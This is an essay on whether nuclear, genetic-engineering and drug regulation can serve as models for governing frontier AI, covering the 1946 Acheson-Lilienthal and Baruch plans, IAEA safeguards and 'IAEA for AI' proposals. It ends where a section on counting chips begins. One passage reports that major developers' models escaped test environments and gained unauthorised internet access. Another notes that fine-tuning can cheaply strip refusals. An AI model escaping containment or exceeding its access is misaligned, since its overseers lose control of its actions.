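# Nuclear, synthetic biology and drug regulation as models for governing advanced AI

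## What borrowing a regulatory model involves

Many proposals for governing advanced artificial intelligence (AI) start from rules that governments already apply to another dangerous technology, most often nuclear technology, genetic engineering or medicines. Sam Altman, chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, told the US Senate in May 2023 that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was a precedent, as the historian Röhrlich recounts in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*. The comparison is still in political use, as in AFP's September 2026 report *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons*. Whether the borrowing makes sense depends on what an AI model is and what the older rules control.

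### What a frontier model is

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Some definitions also include potential danger as a criterion. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) uses the term for highly capable models that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety.

An AI model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that combines them with an input to compute an output. Training sets the weights. The developer starts with random values, gives the program a stretch of text with the next word hidden, compares its guess with the real word, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the real word more likely. Repeating this over trillions of words takes thousands of specialised chips weeks or months. Later rounds of training reward useful answers and solved problems, and teach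 the model to refuse some requests. The computing power needed for training is usually called compute, and is measured in chips or in individual arithmetic operations (FLOP). Developers don't program the model's abilities by hand, so they find out what it can do largely by testing it after training.

A trained model's weights are a file that costs almost nothing to copy. The copy works as well as the original, and anyone who has it can run the model on suitable hardware without asking the developer. Some companies therefore keep the weights on their own servers and sell access. Others publish them as open-weight models, which anyone may download, modify and run. Developers cannot recall weights once they have published them. In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) contrasts nuclear fission, which needs rare materials and complex infrastructure, with AI models, which spread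 cheaply once the weights are out.

A model can also change after its release. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of examples, can add a skill or remove the model's refusals at a tiny fraction of the cost of the original training. Connecting a model to tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code, expands what it can do without changing its weights. The system people use a year after release may therefore be quite different from the one that was tested.

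### The three fields

Nuclear rules apply to materials and plants. A bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and the IAEA inspects civil facilities in states without nuclear weapons to check that nobody diverts such material to military use. These checks are called safeguards. National regulators license the reactors. Röhrlich finds the usual account of the system's origin too simple. In that account, leaders shocked by the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945 resolved to stop the spread of the bomb. The first international nuclear authority was created more than a decade later, in 1957, and President Eisenhower's proposal for it also served to legitimise nuclear technology and to claim American leadership in it.

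Genetic engineering rules apply to experiments and organisms, and scientists wrote the first ones in response to a new technique rather than a disaster. In the early 1970s, researchers learned to join DNA from different species, and some feared that modified microbes might cause cancer in people. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, describes how leading scientists halted certain experiments until attendees at a 1975 conference in Asilomar, California, agreed on restrictions, which US research guidelines then incorporated.

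Drug law applies to a particular product for a particular use. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a new medicine. In 1938, after a liquid antibiotic made with a poisonous solvent killed about a hundred people, Congress first required evidence of safety before sale. It added evidence of effectiveness in 1962, after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly outside the US. This is a form of approval regulation, a regime that requires tests and lets a regulator forbid the next step based on the results. Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell have worked out the conditions under which approval regulation could suit AI.

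### Copying an institution and learning from one

Copying an institution means giving a new body the same powers over a comparable object. For instance, inspectors could count chips as the IAEA counts plutonium. This works only if AI has the features that the original institution depends on. Learning from an institution is much less demanding, because the two technologies need not be very alike and a failure can be as instructive as a success.

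Hatz systematically reviewed works that draw on nuclear history, strategy or institutions to make recommendations about AI. She searched academic databases and the web and selected 43 works. Many stress the differences between AI and nuclear technology. AI is software with uses across the whole economy, private companies lead its development, it is developing quickly, and experts disagree about its risks. Hatz finds three uses of the comparison that remain valid despite these differences.

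Borrowing a regulatory model can involve borrowing its vocabulary. Cold War strategists developed a precise language for deterrence and arms races, and writers on AI adapt it even where the facts differ. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues turned "mutual assured destruction" into "mutual assured AI malfunction", the idea that rivals who can attack each other's AI infrastructure might deter each other from a solo bid for superintelligence. Another group combined the nuclear arms race with the economics of patent races, and concluded that investment in safety can raise total risk when it encourages developers to deploy immature systems sooner.

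Toby Ord studied how Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project, the wartime American atomic bomb programme. He concluded that AI developers should not plan to leave safety work until just before they build something very powerful, because even with security as good as the project's, rivals would be close behind and little time would remain.

The last use is to widen the range of options. Governments in the 1940s seriously discussed giving an international body a monopoly over dangerous nuclear activities. They did not do it, but that discussion makes it sound less absurd to propose today an international monopoly over large amounts of compute.

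Hatz's review covers 43 works. She left out those that discussed the analogy without engaging closely with a nuclear case, and those that made no recommendations. The review is therefore good evidence of how scholars who find the comparison useful apply it, but it is not evidence that the ministers and legislators critics worry about reason better with it.

Their worry has some support. *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors* (Maas, 2023) collects 55 analogies for AI, from "brain" to "weapon of mass destruction", and reviews how metaphors affect policy. In a 2011 experiment, people who read about crime as a "beast" leaned towards tougher policing, while those who read about it as a "virus" gave more weight to public-health-style remedies. The effect was limited, since most people in both groups favoured tougher policing.

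A poor comparison probably does more harm when lawmakers write it into a statute. A law has to name some object as a stand-in for the harm it is meant to prevent, and the object may not match the harm, or may stop matching it as technology changes. US export controls of the 1990s set thresholds for "high-performance computers" that did not account for computers getting faster. The Outer Space Treaty banned nuclear weapons in orbit, and the Soviet Union then developed a system that could put them in space without technically putting them in orbit. Maas suggests asking which features each analogy highlights, which it hides, and what follows for regulation, rather than giving up analogies.

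Other critics object to the nuclear comparison in particular. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) describes the nuclear regime as essentially an export cartel, which works when its members control something that nobody else can get without them. It argues that AI has no such input, so talk of an "IAEA for AI" raises false hopes of stopping the spread of models and diverts effort from more practical measures. A 2026 essay in *Foreign Affairs*, which the Romanian news site Digi24 covered in *„Norocul se poate epuiza”* ("Luck can run out"), adds that the comparison credits nuclear control with more success than the history supports.

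Hatz's defence works well for seminars and strategy papers, but much less well for a draft treaty. The critics borrow models too. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, reject the IAEA as a model and then recommend something like the FDA, along with the European Union's reference laboratory for genetically modified food. The AI Frontiers article also lists the FDA among better models, along with the UN agencies for aviation and telecommunications. Almost everyone in this debate wants to borrow a model, but they disagree about which one, and few of them apply the same test to the model they like as to the one they dislike.

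### RAND's conditional answer

Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, came closer to a common test. He compared the governance of nuclear technology, the internet, encryption products and genetic engineering, and scored each on four characteristics. (Dual use means that a technology serves both beneficial and harmful ends, in his account chiefly civilian and military ones.)

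| | Risky for security or safety | Dual use | Hard for newcomers to develop | Physical assets that someone can control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear technology | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Internet | No | Yes | Less so over time | Yes |
| Encryption products | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Genetic engineering | Yes | No | No | Yes |

Some of these scores are debatable. The "no" for dual use under genetic engineering describes policy at the time of the Asilomar conference, as Vermeer says in a note, and few people would give that answer about biotechnology now. He also discusses whether the people concerned agree on the risks and on the norms that should govern the technology, a factor the table omits.

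Vermeer concludes that parts of the nuclear model may fit if AI poses serious risks of broad harm, takes substantial resources to acquire and use, and involves physical assets that can be monitored. If AI poses minimal risks, governments can fund early work and leave standards largely to private bodies, as they did with the internet. If AI is dangerous and easy to develop, he prefers the example of genetic engineering, where trusted scientific bodies helped researchers agree on norms.

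For that last situation, Vermeer cites encryption as an example to avoid. The US government classed encryption products as munitions and restricted exports of strong versions for about two decades. Determined users abroad got them anyway, and there is some evidence that American software firms lost sales to foreign competitors. Designers also built deliberately weak "export-grade" options into technical standards, and these remained after the policy ended. Researchers linked the practice to flaws they found as late as 2023 in a radio standard that public safety organisations use. Vermeer therefore advises caution about any scheme that depends heavily on controlling the distribution of software or model weights.

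This is a framework for sorting cases, and Vermeer did not predict which kind of AI would arrive. Some of his conditions have become clearer since 2024.

The minimal-risk condition now looks hard to defend for frontier models, though it still fits plenty of ordinary AI software. According to Digi24, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have all disclosed that advanced models got out of their test environments and gained unauthorised access to the internet. The incidents have so far caused no large-scale damage.

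How much control resources and physical assets offer over an AI model depends on the stage of the model's life. AI Frontiers concedes that the supply of the most advanced chips depends on very few firms: NVIDIA dominates their design, TSMC in Taiwan dominates their manufacture, and the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that TSMC relies on. This allows real control over training, although reports of large-scale smuggling of NVIDIA chips to China suggest that the control is imperfect. It gives much less control over a capable model that people have already downloaded, copied and modified. The same model can therefore meet the conditions for nuclear-style control during training and be closer to the genetic engineering case once someone publishes its weights. Vermeer's scenarios sort AI by kind, and they would probably work better if they also sorted it by stage.

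Agreement about the risks is still the least satisfied condition. Vermeer doubted that speculative or ambiguous dangers could support a strong consensus. Afina and Lewis wrote in 2023 that there was "no hard scientific evidence" of an existential risk from AI. The incidents of 2026 have alarmed officials in Washington, but according to the *Foreign Affairs* essay, they are too remote from most people's lives to sustain the political pressure that long-term oversight needs.

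### Five transfer questions

The RAND table leaves out whether anyone can measure the harm before it happens and whether anyone can undo a mistake, both of which matter a great deal for AI. Adding them gives five transfer questions, which apply equally to every model, whether one likes or distrusts it.

1. What is the regulated unit, the thing to which the rule applies? Nuclear safeguards have an unusually good one. Nobody can build a nuclear weapon without special materials such as plutonium, so an inspector who accounts for the material has accounted for the possible bombs, whatever the owner intends.

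2. Can anyone detect the regulated activity? A nuclear test is an event that other states can track from a distance, and this gives a treaty against testing something to work with. A ban on thinking about bomb design would have nothing comparable.

3. Can anyone measure the harm beforehand? The biologists who stopped their experiments before Asilomar could describe the danger they feared, but they could not say how likely it was. They had to choose precautions first and learn about the hazard later.

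4. Can anyone reverse a mistake? South Africa built nuclear weapons and then dismantled them. Secrets about how to build such weapons behave differently, and Vermeer notes that each failure to protect them was irreversible.

5. Who accepts the rule, and who enforces it? In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of the first babies from gene-edited embryos, in breach of his country's regulations and after public warnings from other scientists. Some fellow researchers had known of the work and did not stop it. A court sent him to prison for three years, by which time the children had been born. Röhrlich draws a related lesson from nuclear history: the instruments that came into force were the ones states would agree to, which were not always the most reliable on offer.

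## The 1946 plan for international ownership of atomic energy

The most ambitious nuclear scheme that states failed to agree on was a 1946 American plan to put the dangerous parts of atomic energy under international ownership. The United States was then the only country with atomic bombs. Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, chaired a committee on how to control them, which gave the work to five consultants. David Lilienthal, who had run a federal power and development agency, led the group. The others were J. Robert Oppenheimer, the leading physicist of the Manhattan Project, and three industrial executives. After seven weeks of work, they produced *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), which set out what historians call the Acheson-Lilienthal plan.

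### Why the consultants gave up on inspection

The consultants began, as most people did in 1946, with the idea that nations would promise not to build bombs and international inspectors would check that they kept the promise. But a country that wants electricity and a country that wants bombs do mostly the same things. They mine and refine the same ore, and they can run the same reactors, which produce plutonium whatever the owner intends. The two programmes separate only near the end, so until then an inspector can't tell from a plant which one the country is pursuing.

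Inspectors would therefore have to watch every stage on every route from ore to weapon. The consultants cited an estimate that a single diffusion plant, which enriches uranium, would need 300 inspectors. Inspectors would have to question staff of any rank and keep track of where scientists, and probably students, were working. They would also need to understand the technology as well as the operators did, because they could not look for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of. Yet few people with that much expertise would want a career of auditing and looking for bad faith. The consultants also expected Americans to resent foreigners prying into their industrial secrets as much as anyone else would.

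The 1946 plan gave more weight to its political argument than to its technical one. If every nation runs its own reactors, each has reason to fear that a neighbour will suddenly convert its reactors to making bombs, and this fear is itself a motive to start a secret programme. Inspection does not remove that motive and may even make things worse, because an inspector challenges the host's good faith with every question.

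The consultants still wanted inspectors. They looked for a way to make the inspectors' job small enough to do.

### What international ownership would add

International control was possible because no chain reaction could start without uranium. Thorium could also yield bomb material, but only with a substantial amount of uranium to begin with. Both metals occur in rich concentrations only under special geological conditions, and in 1946 neither had much commercial use. The consultants conceded that control would be vastly harder if atomic energy could come from clay or iron.

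Controlling an essential input can work even if a technical forecast behind it is wrong. The 1946 plan assumed that people would not be able to release energy by fusing light elements in the foreseeable future, but the United States tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952. A hydrogen bomb still needs a fission bomb to set it off, so uranium remained the bottleneck.

The plan called for an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. It counted an activity as dangerous if it offered a solution to one of three problems: getting the raw material, producing enough plutonium or enriched uranium of the right quality, or turning that material into a weapon. Only the Authority could carry out dangerous activities. Nations and companies could do the rest under licence, including medical work with radioactive tracers, research with small reactors, and power generation with "denatured" fuel, which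 is mixed with a substance that makes it unsuitable for bombs.

International ownership would mainly have made violations easier to detect. If a treaty allows countries to mine uranium for peaceful purposes, an inspector who finds a mine has to establish what the ore is for. If only the Authority may mine uranium, any other mine is a violation from the day it opens, and nobody has to prove intent. This is the best idea in the plan and the one that applies most directly to AI.

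The Authority would also run plants and do research, including research on atomic explosives, so that its staff would know at least as much as anyone trying to evade them. It would spread its plants and stockpiles among countries. The consultants did not expect it to defend a plant against the host government. If one government seized the plants on its soil, the others would have similar ones on theirs, so the seizure would give it no great lead.

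Denaturing was the weakest part of the plan. Because of it, the consultants had hoped to leave about half of all atomic power to nations and private firms. But it is not technically possible in the way people then believed, as Zaidi and Dafoe note in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), a history written to draw lessons for technologies such as AI.

### Baruch's changes and the Soviet reply

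President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, largely because conservatives in Congress would accept him. Baruch kept the Authority but left more of the mining and refining to private industry. His speech of 14 June, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), also made punishment central. Nations would fix penalties in advance for offences such as possessing a bomb or seizing one of the Authority's plants, and no permanent member of the UN Security Council could use its veto to protect a violator. Baruch argued that there would be little time to respond, since a state that seized a plant might have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. The consultants had relied much more on early warning. The Los Alamos National Laboratory describes their plan as relying on transparency and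 cooperative security for enforcement, rather than immediate punishment.

The order of steps caused as much trouble. Baruch proposed that the United States stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the control system, including its punishments, was working. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that a survey of uranium deposits would come early, so the Soviet Union would reveal its resources before the United States gave up anything comparable. They call this a hidden American veto, since the United States could take the information and leave. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, complained that the Soviets' only two bargaining advantages were American ignorance of their uranium and of their scientific progress, and that the plan required them to give up both at the start.

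Baruch didn't invent this problem. The consultants had also made control of raw materials the Authority's first job and had set no date for the end of American bomb production. They assured their readers that a breakdown during the transition would leave the United States in a favourable position. They treated the timetable as something for negotiators to settle later, which might decide whether other nations accepted the plan but not whether it would work. This seems to me the wrong place to divide the problem, 

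because for the Soviet Union the timetable was a large part of the plan.

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the reverse order five days after Baruch's speech. According to a press report of the time, *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, signatories to his draft would outlaw atomic weapons, destroy existing stocks within three months and pass laws with severe penalties within six. Only the United States had any bombs to destroy. In July, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*, he said that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection. He also denied that he wanted to leave punishment to national governments alone, saying that the Security Council could impose sanctions. But he insisted on keeping the veto, so the Soviet Union could have blocked any sanctions against itself. His draft was close to the ban the consultants had rejected because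 it relied on good faith.

The two sides moved a little closer, and by December Gromyko accepted that inspectors could make day-to-day decisions by majority vote. On 30 December the commission adopted a report built on Baruch's principles by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Kihss (1946), in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, called this a triumph for the American plan. The report then went to the Security Council, where the veto still applied, and the Authority was never created. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. The American and Soviet arsenals grew from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 10,000 in 1959.

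### Competing explanations of the failure

Zaidi and Dafoe call the plan's failure overdetermined, meaning that it had more than enough causes. Stalin was set on having his own bomb after August 1945 and opposed foreign inspectors on Soviet soil. Many American officials thought they needed the bomb to defend Europe and expected their monopoly to last for years. Even with goodwill on both sides, any monitoring thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have shown them where to bomb the Soviet programme.

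Zaidi and Dafoe also find plenty of bad diplomacy, though they doubt that better diplomacy would have produced an agreement. Baruch rewrote the plan partly out of vanity. He also spent months arguing over the Security Council veto, which mattered little because states facing a serious violation could go to war whatever the Council decided.

Boudreaux and colleagues at RAND (2025) put more weight on fairness. According to Hatz's summary of their work, the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it looked like an attempt to cement American dominance. They think the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, by contrast, became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb.

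These explanations overlap, but they lead to different advice. If unfair terms were the main obstacle, a country with a lead in AI should offer better ones. If Stalin would have refused any terms, a better offer would have achieved little without a change of leadership or in the balance of power. The evidence about Stalin supports Zaidi and Dafoe. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. The Soviet documents in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily believe an agreement was possible or desirable. Still, this is a single case, and historians know less about the Soviet side than about the American side.

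The claim about the Non-Proliferation Treaty fits the dates, but the treaty required less of the superpowers than Baruch's plan would have. It let them keep their weapons while other countries promised not to acquire any. Baruch's plan would have required the United States to give up its bombs and the Soviet Union to give up building them. Mutual vulnerability may have made the treaty possible without being enough to secure agreement on Baruch's plan.

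*Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, draws the further lesson that countries resist giving up sovereignty even when doing so would be best for humanity. It adds that the loss of power in arms control is largely symbolic, but the 1946 plan is evidence against this. The Soviet Union would have had to open its territory to foreign surveyors, and the United States would have lost a monopoly that its generals were counting on.

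### The AI versions

The closest AI equivalent is a single international project, in which governments would build the most capable models together in one institution and ban such work everywhere else. Emery-Xu and colleagues (2024) explicitly revive the Acheson-Lilienthal idea of international control. According to Hatz, they accept that it would require states to give up a great deal of sovereignty and has no modern precedent, but argue that emerging technologies may need governance on that scale.

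Compute would take the place of uranium in such a scheme. If only the joint project may train a model above a certain compute limit, any other training run above that limit is a violation, whatever its owner plans to do with the model. This means nobody has to measure beforehand how dangerous the model would be.

Other campaigners want to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI more intelligent than humans, without a joint project. In 2026, bills to this effect were associated with Alex Sobel in the United Kingdom and with Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar in the United States. Such a ban resembles Gromyko's draft more than Lilienthal's plan, and the consultants' objection to outlawing the bomb applies to it. Ordinary commercial models and attempts at superintelligence use the same chips and many of the same methods, so an inspector would have to guess what a developer intended to build. A ban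 on a visible step, such as very large training runs, would be easier to check.

A national law also leaves foreign developers free to continue. Its supporters can reply that some country has to go first, and that a leading country is more credible if it restrains its own companies than if it only asks its rivals to stop.

### How well the comparison holds

Chips are less suited to international control than uranium was in 1946. Few businesses needed uranium then, so an international monopoly would have disrupted little, whereas advanced chips run a large part of the digital economy. The compute needed for a given ability can also fall as methods improve, and a fixed threshold would then miss dangerous work. The consultants foresaw a similar problem with enrichment plants, which were huge in 1946, though they said no law of nature required this. They wanted the Authority to keep redrawing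 the line between safe and dangerous work, and an AI authority would have to redraw it much more often.

The plan's protection against seizure would work poorly for AI. A government that seized a reactor in 1946 would still have needed months to build a bomb, which would have given others time to react. A government that copied a model's weights could run the model as soon as it had suitable hardware, and the other members might not notice. Spreading copies among the member states would preserve a balance between them, but it would also create more places to steal from. Denatured fuel has no good equivalent either. The closest is training a model to refuse certain requests, which fine-tuning can cheaply undo.

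The plan's reception would also depend on who proposes it. American companies design most of the advanced chips, so China would see a freeze at today's level much as Moscow saw Baruch's plan. An American request that China declare its data centres before American laboratories opened their own would repeat the mistake made over uranium. Supporters can answer that this objection concerns only the terms, and that both sides could make their declarations on the same day. Zaidi and Dafoe also judged in 2021 that the great powers knew more about each other, and had more compatible economic systems, than in 1946. That helps, but even with simultaneous disclosure, each side would still worry about what the other will do with the information.

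Ownership is a harder problem now. Truman's government owned the bombs and the main plants, so it could offer to hand them over. Private companies hold the leading AI models, and a government would have to buy out or compel those companies before it could contribute the models to a joint project. Supporters can fairly say that companies, unlike rival states, are subject to a government's laws. However, a transfer would disrupt far more than it would have in 1946, because many customers already depend on the products.

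Critics also point out that AI has had no disaster comparable to Hiroshima. The physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to support international control in 1944, before anyone had tested a bomb, but he mainly made Roosevelt wonder whether Bohr was a security risk. Within months of Hiroshima, international control was official American policy. The AI incidents of 2026 have had no comparable effect. But a disaster might help supporters of international control less than they expect. Hiroshima also led Stalin to speed up his bomb programme, and a demonstration of what AI can do could persuade governments that they need more of it.

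Mutual vulnerability, the condition that Boudreaux and colleagues stress, may develop slowly in AI. A country that can retaliate after any nuclear attack gains little from more bombs, so at some point rivals can safely stop building them. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious stopping point for AI. Boudreaux and colleagues think a broad agreement is unlikely until the major powers share an understanding of what stability in AI would mean.

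The United States and China announced an AI dialogue in September 2026. A dialogue falls far short of joint ownership, and the events of 1946 are a reason not to read too much into talks between rivals. By the middle of that year, according to Zaidi and Dafoe, American officials had given up on international control and kept negotiating for propaganda, while the Soviet side did the same and tried to learn about the American programme. Disclosures that both governments would rather not make, such as a simultaneous exchange of lists of their largest data centres, would be much better evidence that they were serious.

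## Nuclear safeguards and an "IAEA for AI"

The IAEA, the agency that states did agree to create, owns no mines and runs no reactors. Its inspectors visit nuclear plants owned by others and check that no material is missing, which is close to the job that the consultants of 1946 thought hopeless. An "IAEA for AI" would try to do the same with computer chips and training runs. Whether it could depends on the details of nuclear bookkeeping, which is what the inspectors do best.

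### The treaty bargain

Most of the agency's inspection work comes from the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. Article III obliges states without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards, whose only purpose is to verify that these states keep their promise not to acquire such weapons. In exchange, they keep their right to civil nuclear technology, and the five states that already had nuclear weapons promise to negotiate towards disarmament. Article III also allows exports of nuclear material and processing equipment only to states that accept safeguards, so a country that wants a power reactor has a practical reason to sign.

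The five nuclear-weapon states do not have to accept inspections. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reports that other countries feared a commercial disadvantage if inspectors visited only their plants. The weapon states eased that fear by volunteering civil facilities for inspection. The IAEA chooses which ones to inspect, but only from a list the state provides.

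### How inspectors account for material

Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, the standard kind for NPT members, a state tells the IAEA where its nuclear facilities are and how much material each holds. The template is the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972). Its objective, as quoted in the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA’s Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, is the "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material" from peaceful activities. The agency has defined both "timely" and "significant" numerically.

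A significant quantity is roughly the amount from which, allowing for losses in processing, nobody can rule out that a state could make a bomb. "Timely" depends on the conversion time, which is how long a state that had everything else ready would need to turn the material into metal bomb components. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* gives these values:

| Starting material | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
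|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| The same, as oxide or another pure compound | As above | 1–3 weeks |
| The same, inside used reactor fuel | As above | 1–3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

The IAEA typically carries out routine inspections every one, three or twelve months, depending on the material. Monthly inspections are too infrequent to catch someone who needs only ten days, so the agency adds inspections at random times. Baker mentions critics who think even this schedule is out of date, because modern plants enrich uranium much faster than those of the 1970s. Critics also argue that a competent designer could make a bomb with between an eighth and a half of the official quantity.

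At each plant, inspectors check the operator's accounts by calculating the material unaccounted for:

*material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock*

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 120 kg and ships 118 kg. It should then have 502 kg. If the year-end count finds 501.6 kg, 0.4 kg is unaccounted for. The usual causes are plutonium powder or liquid sticking to pipes and measurement error, not theft. But the error grows with the amount handled. A plant that processed 800 kg a year and measured it to within 1 per cent would have an uncertainty of 8 kg, which is one significant quantity, so someone could steal small amounts over time without being detected. The glossary lists exploiting this uncertainty as a known method of concealment, together with using dummy fuel assemblies and borrowing material from another plant for the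 length of an inspection.

Reactors are easier to safeguard because their fuel comes in assemblies that inspectors can count. Inspectors can seal a reactor core after refuelling, and they don't need to recheck the fuel inside while the seal remains intact. They use cameras for a similar purpose in storage areas.

Inspectors measure many containers quickly and roughly, which would expose a few nearly empty ones, and measure a random sample carefully, which would expose a little missing from many. If someone has tampered with one container in ten, checking 22 at random gives a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one of them, since 0.9 multiplied by itself 22 times is about 0.1. The agency aims for a 90 to 95 per cent chance of detection with the most sensitive material. It spent about $150 million on all its verification work in 2022.

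### Sites missing from the books

Even accurate accounts of nuclear material can't reveal a plant that a state never declared. The model Additional Protocol of 1997 was meant to close this gap. States that adopt it must also report uranium mines, nuclear research that uses no nuclear material, and factories that make equipment such as centrifuges. Inspectors can visit these places with 24 hours' notice and, with some exceptions, take environmental samples anywhere in the country. These samples can reveal undeclared work because tiny particles of processed uranium are hard to clean up completely.

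Inspectors still have to know where to look. Baker concludes that tips from national intelligence agencies are irreplaceable, since the IAEA has no spies and no comprehensive method of its own for finding secret plants. Intelligence agencies also need the inspectors, because an accusation by one government is easy to dismiss as partisan, whereas a finding by international inspectors can persuade other countries to act.

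According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, 182 states had comprehensive safeguards agreements in force in 2024, and 137 of them also had an Additional Protocol. The IAEA concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 75 of the 137. For another 61, it could conclude this only about declared material. Becoming confident that a state has no undeclared material takes years, so the narrower conclusion does not mean the IAEA suspected those states of cheating.

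When inspectors find an anomaly, they ask the state to explain it, repeat their own measurements and may request special access. If the doubt is serious enough, the agency reports the state to the UN Security Council. It can do this when it cannot verify that the state is complying, even without proof of a bomb programme, although in practice it tends to wait for clear evidence. Governments then decide what to do. The treaty specifies no penalties, and the agency's own are mild, such as ending technical assistance or suspending the privileges of membership.

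### Iraq, North Korea, Syria and Iran

Iraq had a comprehensive safeguards agreement in the 1980s but still came close to building a bomb. It used secret facilities, some on the same site as buildings that inspectors regularly visited. The inspectors checked the declared material correctly but had no practical way to inspect the undeclared buildings nearby. The full programme became known only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War. The failure to detect it earlier led to the Additional Protocol.

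North Korea is the opposite case, because detection worked. In their first checks in 1992, inspectors found that the country had separated more plutonium than it had declared. More than a decade of diplomacy followed, but North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Better measurement would have changed little, because other governments already knew enough to act but could not agree on anything that worked.

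IAEA inspectors overlooked a building in the Syrian desert until Israel bombed it in 2007. In 2011 the agency concluded that the building had "very likely" been an undeclared reactor. Its board reported Syria to the Security Council, which took no action.

Iranian whistleblowers revealed Iran's secret nuclear work in the early 2000s. *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (Wasil, 2024) describes the inspections that followed, the finding that Iran had broken its obligations, the UN sanctions, and eventually an agreement under which Iran accepted limits and extensive inspections in return for sanctions relief. That agreement took effect in 2016, and the United States left it in 2018. Inspectors later found uranium particles at three sites that Iran had not declared. In June 2025 the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and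 the United States soon joined in. The strikes destroyed equipment, but Iran then suspended cooperation with the agency, which could no longer account for Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium.

Baker's overall count, which ends in early 2023, is more favourable than these four cases suggest. He found that no state had acquired a nuclear weapon while a member of the treaty, although seven had tried, and that none had attempted to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a facility under comprehensive safeguards. It is hard to know how much inspections contributed to this record. They may have deterred diversion, or states may have bypassed the safeguarded facilities, as Iraq did. There is even less evidence about the Additional Protocol, because Iran is the only state known to have pursued a weapons programme while applying one.

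### How the proposal for AI developed

In a May 2023 blog post, OpenAI's leaders proposed an IAEA for "superintelligence efforts". This international authority would inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, and restrict how they deployed and secured their models. It would cover only efforts above some threshold of capability or of resources such as compute. UN Secretary-General António Guterres and the Pope were soon among those calling for some form of international control. Because the post was short, critics had little to criticize beyond the analogy itself.

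*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes that governments first regulate their own developers. A company would notify its government before a very large training run, explain why the run was safe enough, and accept audits of its data centres. An International AI Agency would harmonise these national rules and check that governments applied them. Like the IAEA, it would also promote the technology, by helping poorer countries get access to AI.

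A "Secure Chips Agreement" would be the counterpart of the NPT. Its members would sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to states that the agency had found compliant. Belfield thinks this could work because chip production is so concentrated. Each dual-use good on the list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of states that coordinates nuclear export rules, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in making advanced AI chips have only one to three. These firms are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, so a handful of governments could run the agreement. It would also affect very little of the chip industry, since it would cover fewer than one in 400,000 of the chips made.

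Belfield also answers common objections. One is that governments agreed about nuclear danger in 1957 but do not agree about AI. He replies that testing models will produce the missing evidence. Another is that AI is intangible software. He replies that training it takes physical resources, and that a leading run in 2030 might need tens of millions of chips and 5 gigawatts of power, about as much as a city of a million people uses. He also rejects the claim that the IAEA has failed, citing its success in building consensus on safeguards and monitoring for violations.

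The second reply is the strongest, but it covers only training. The first has come partly true: the incidents of 2026 made governments more worried, but few have moved towards inspections. The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments in August 2025, but gave neither any inspectors. A month later Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to assert central control over AI. Altman nevertheless repeated in a February 2026 speech that the world might need something like the IAEA.

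### Counting chips

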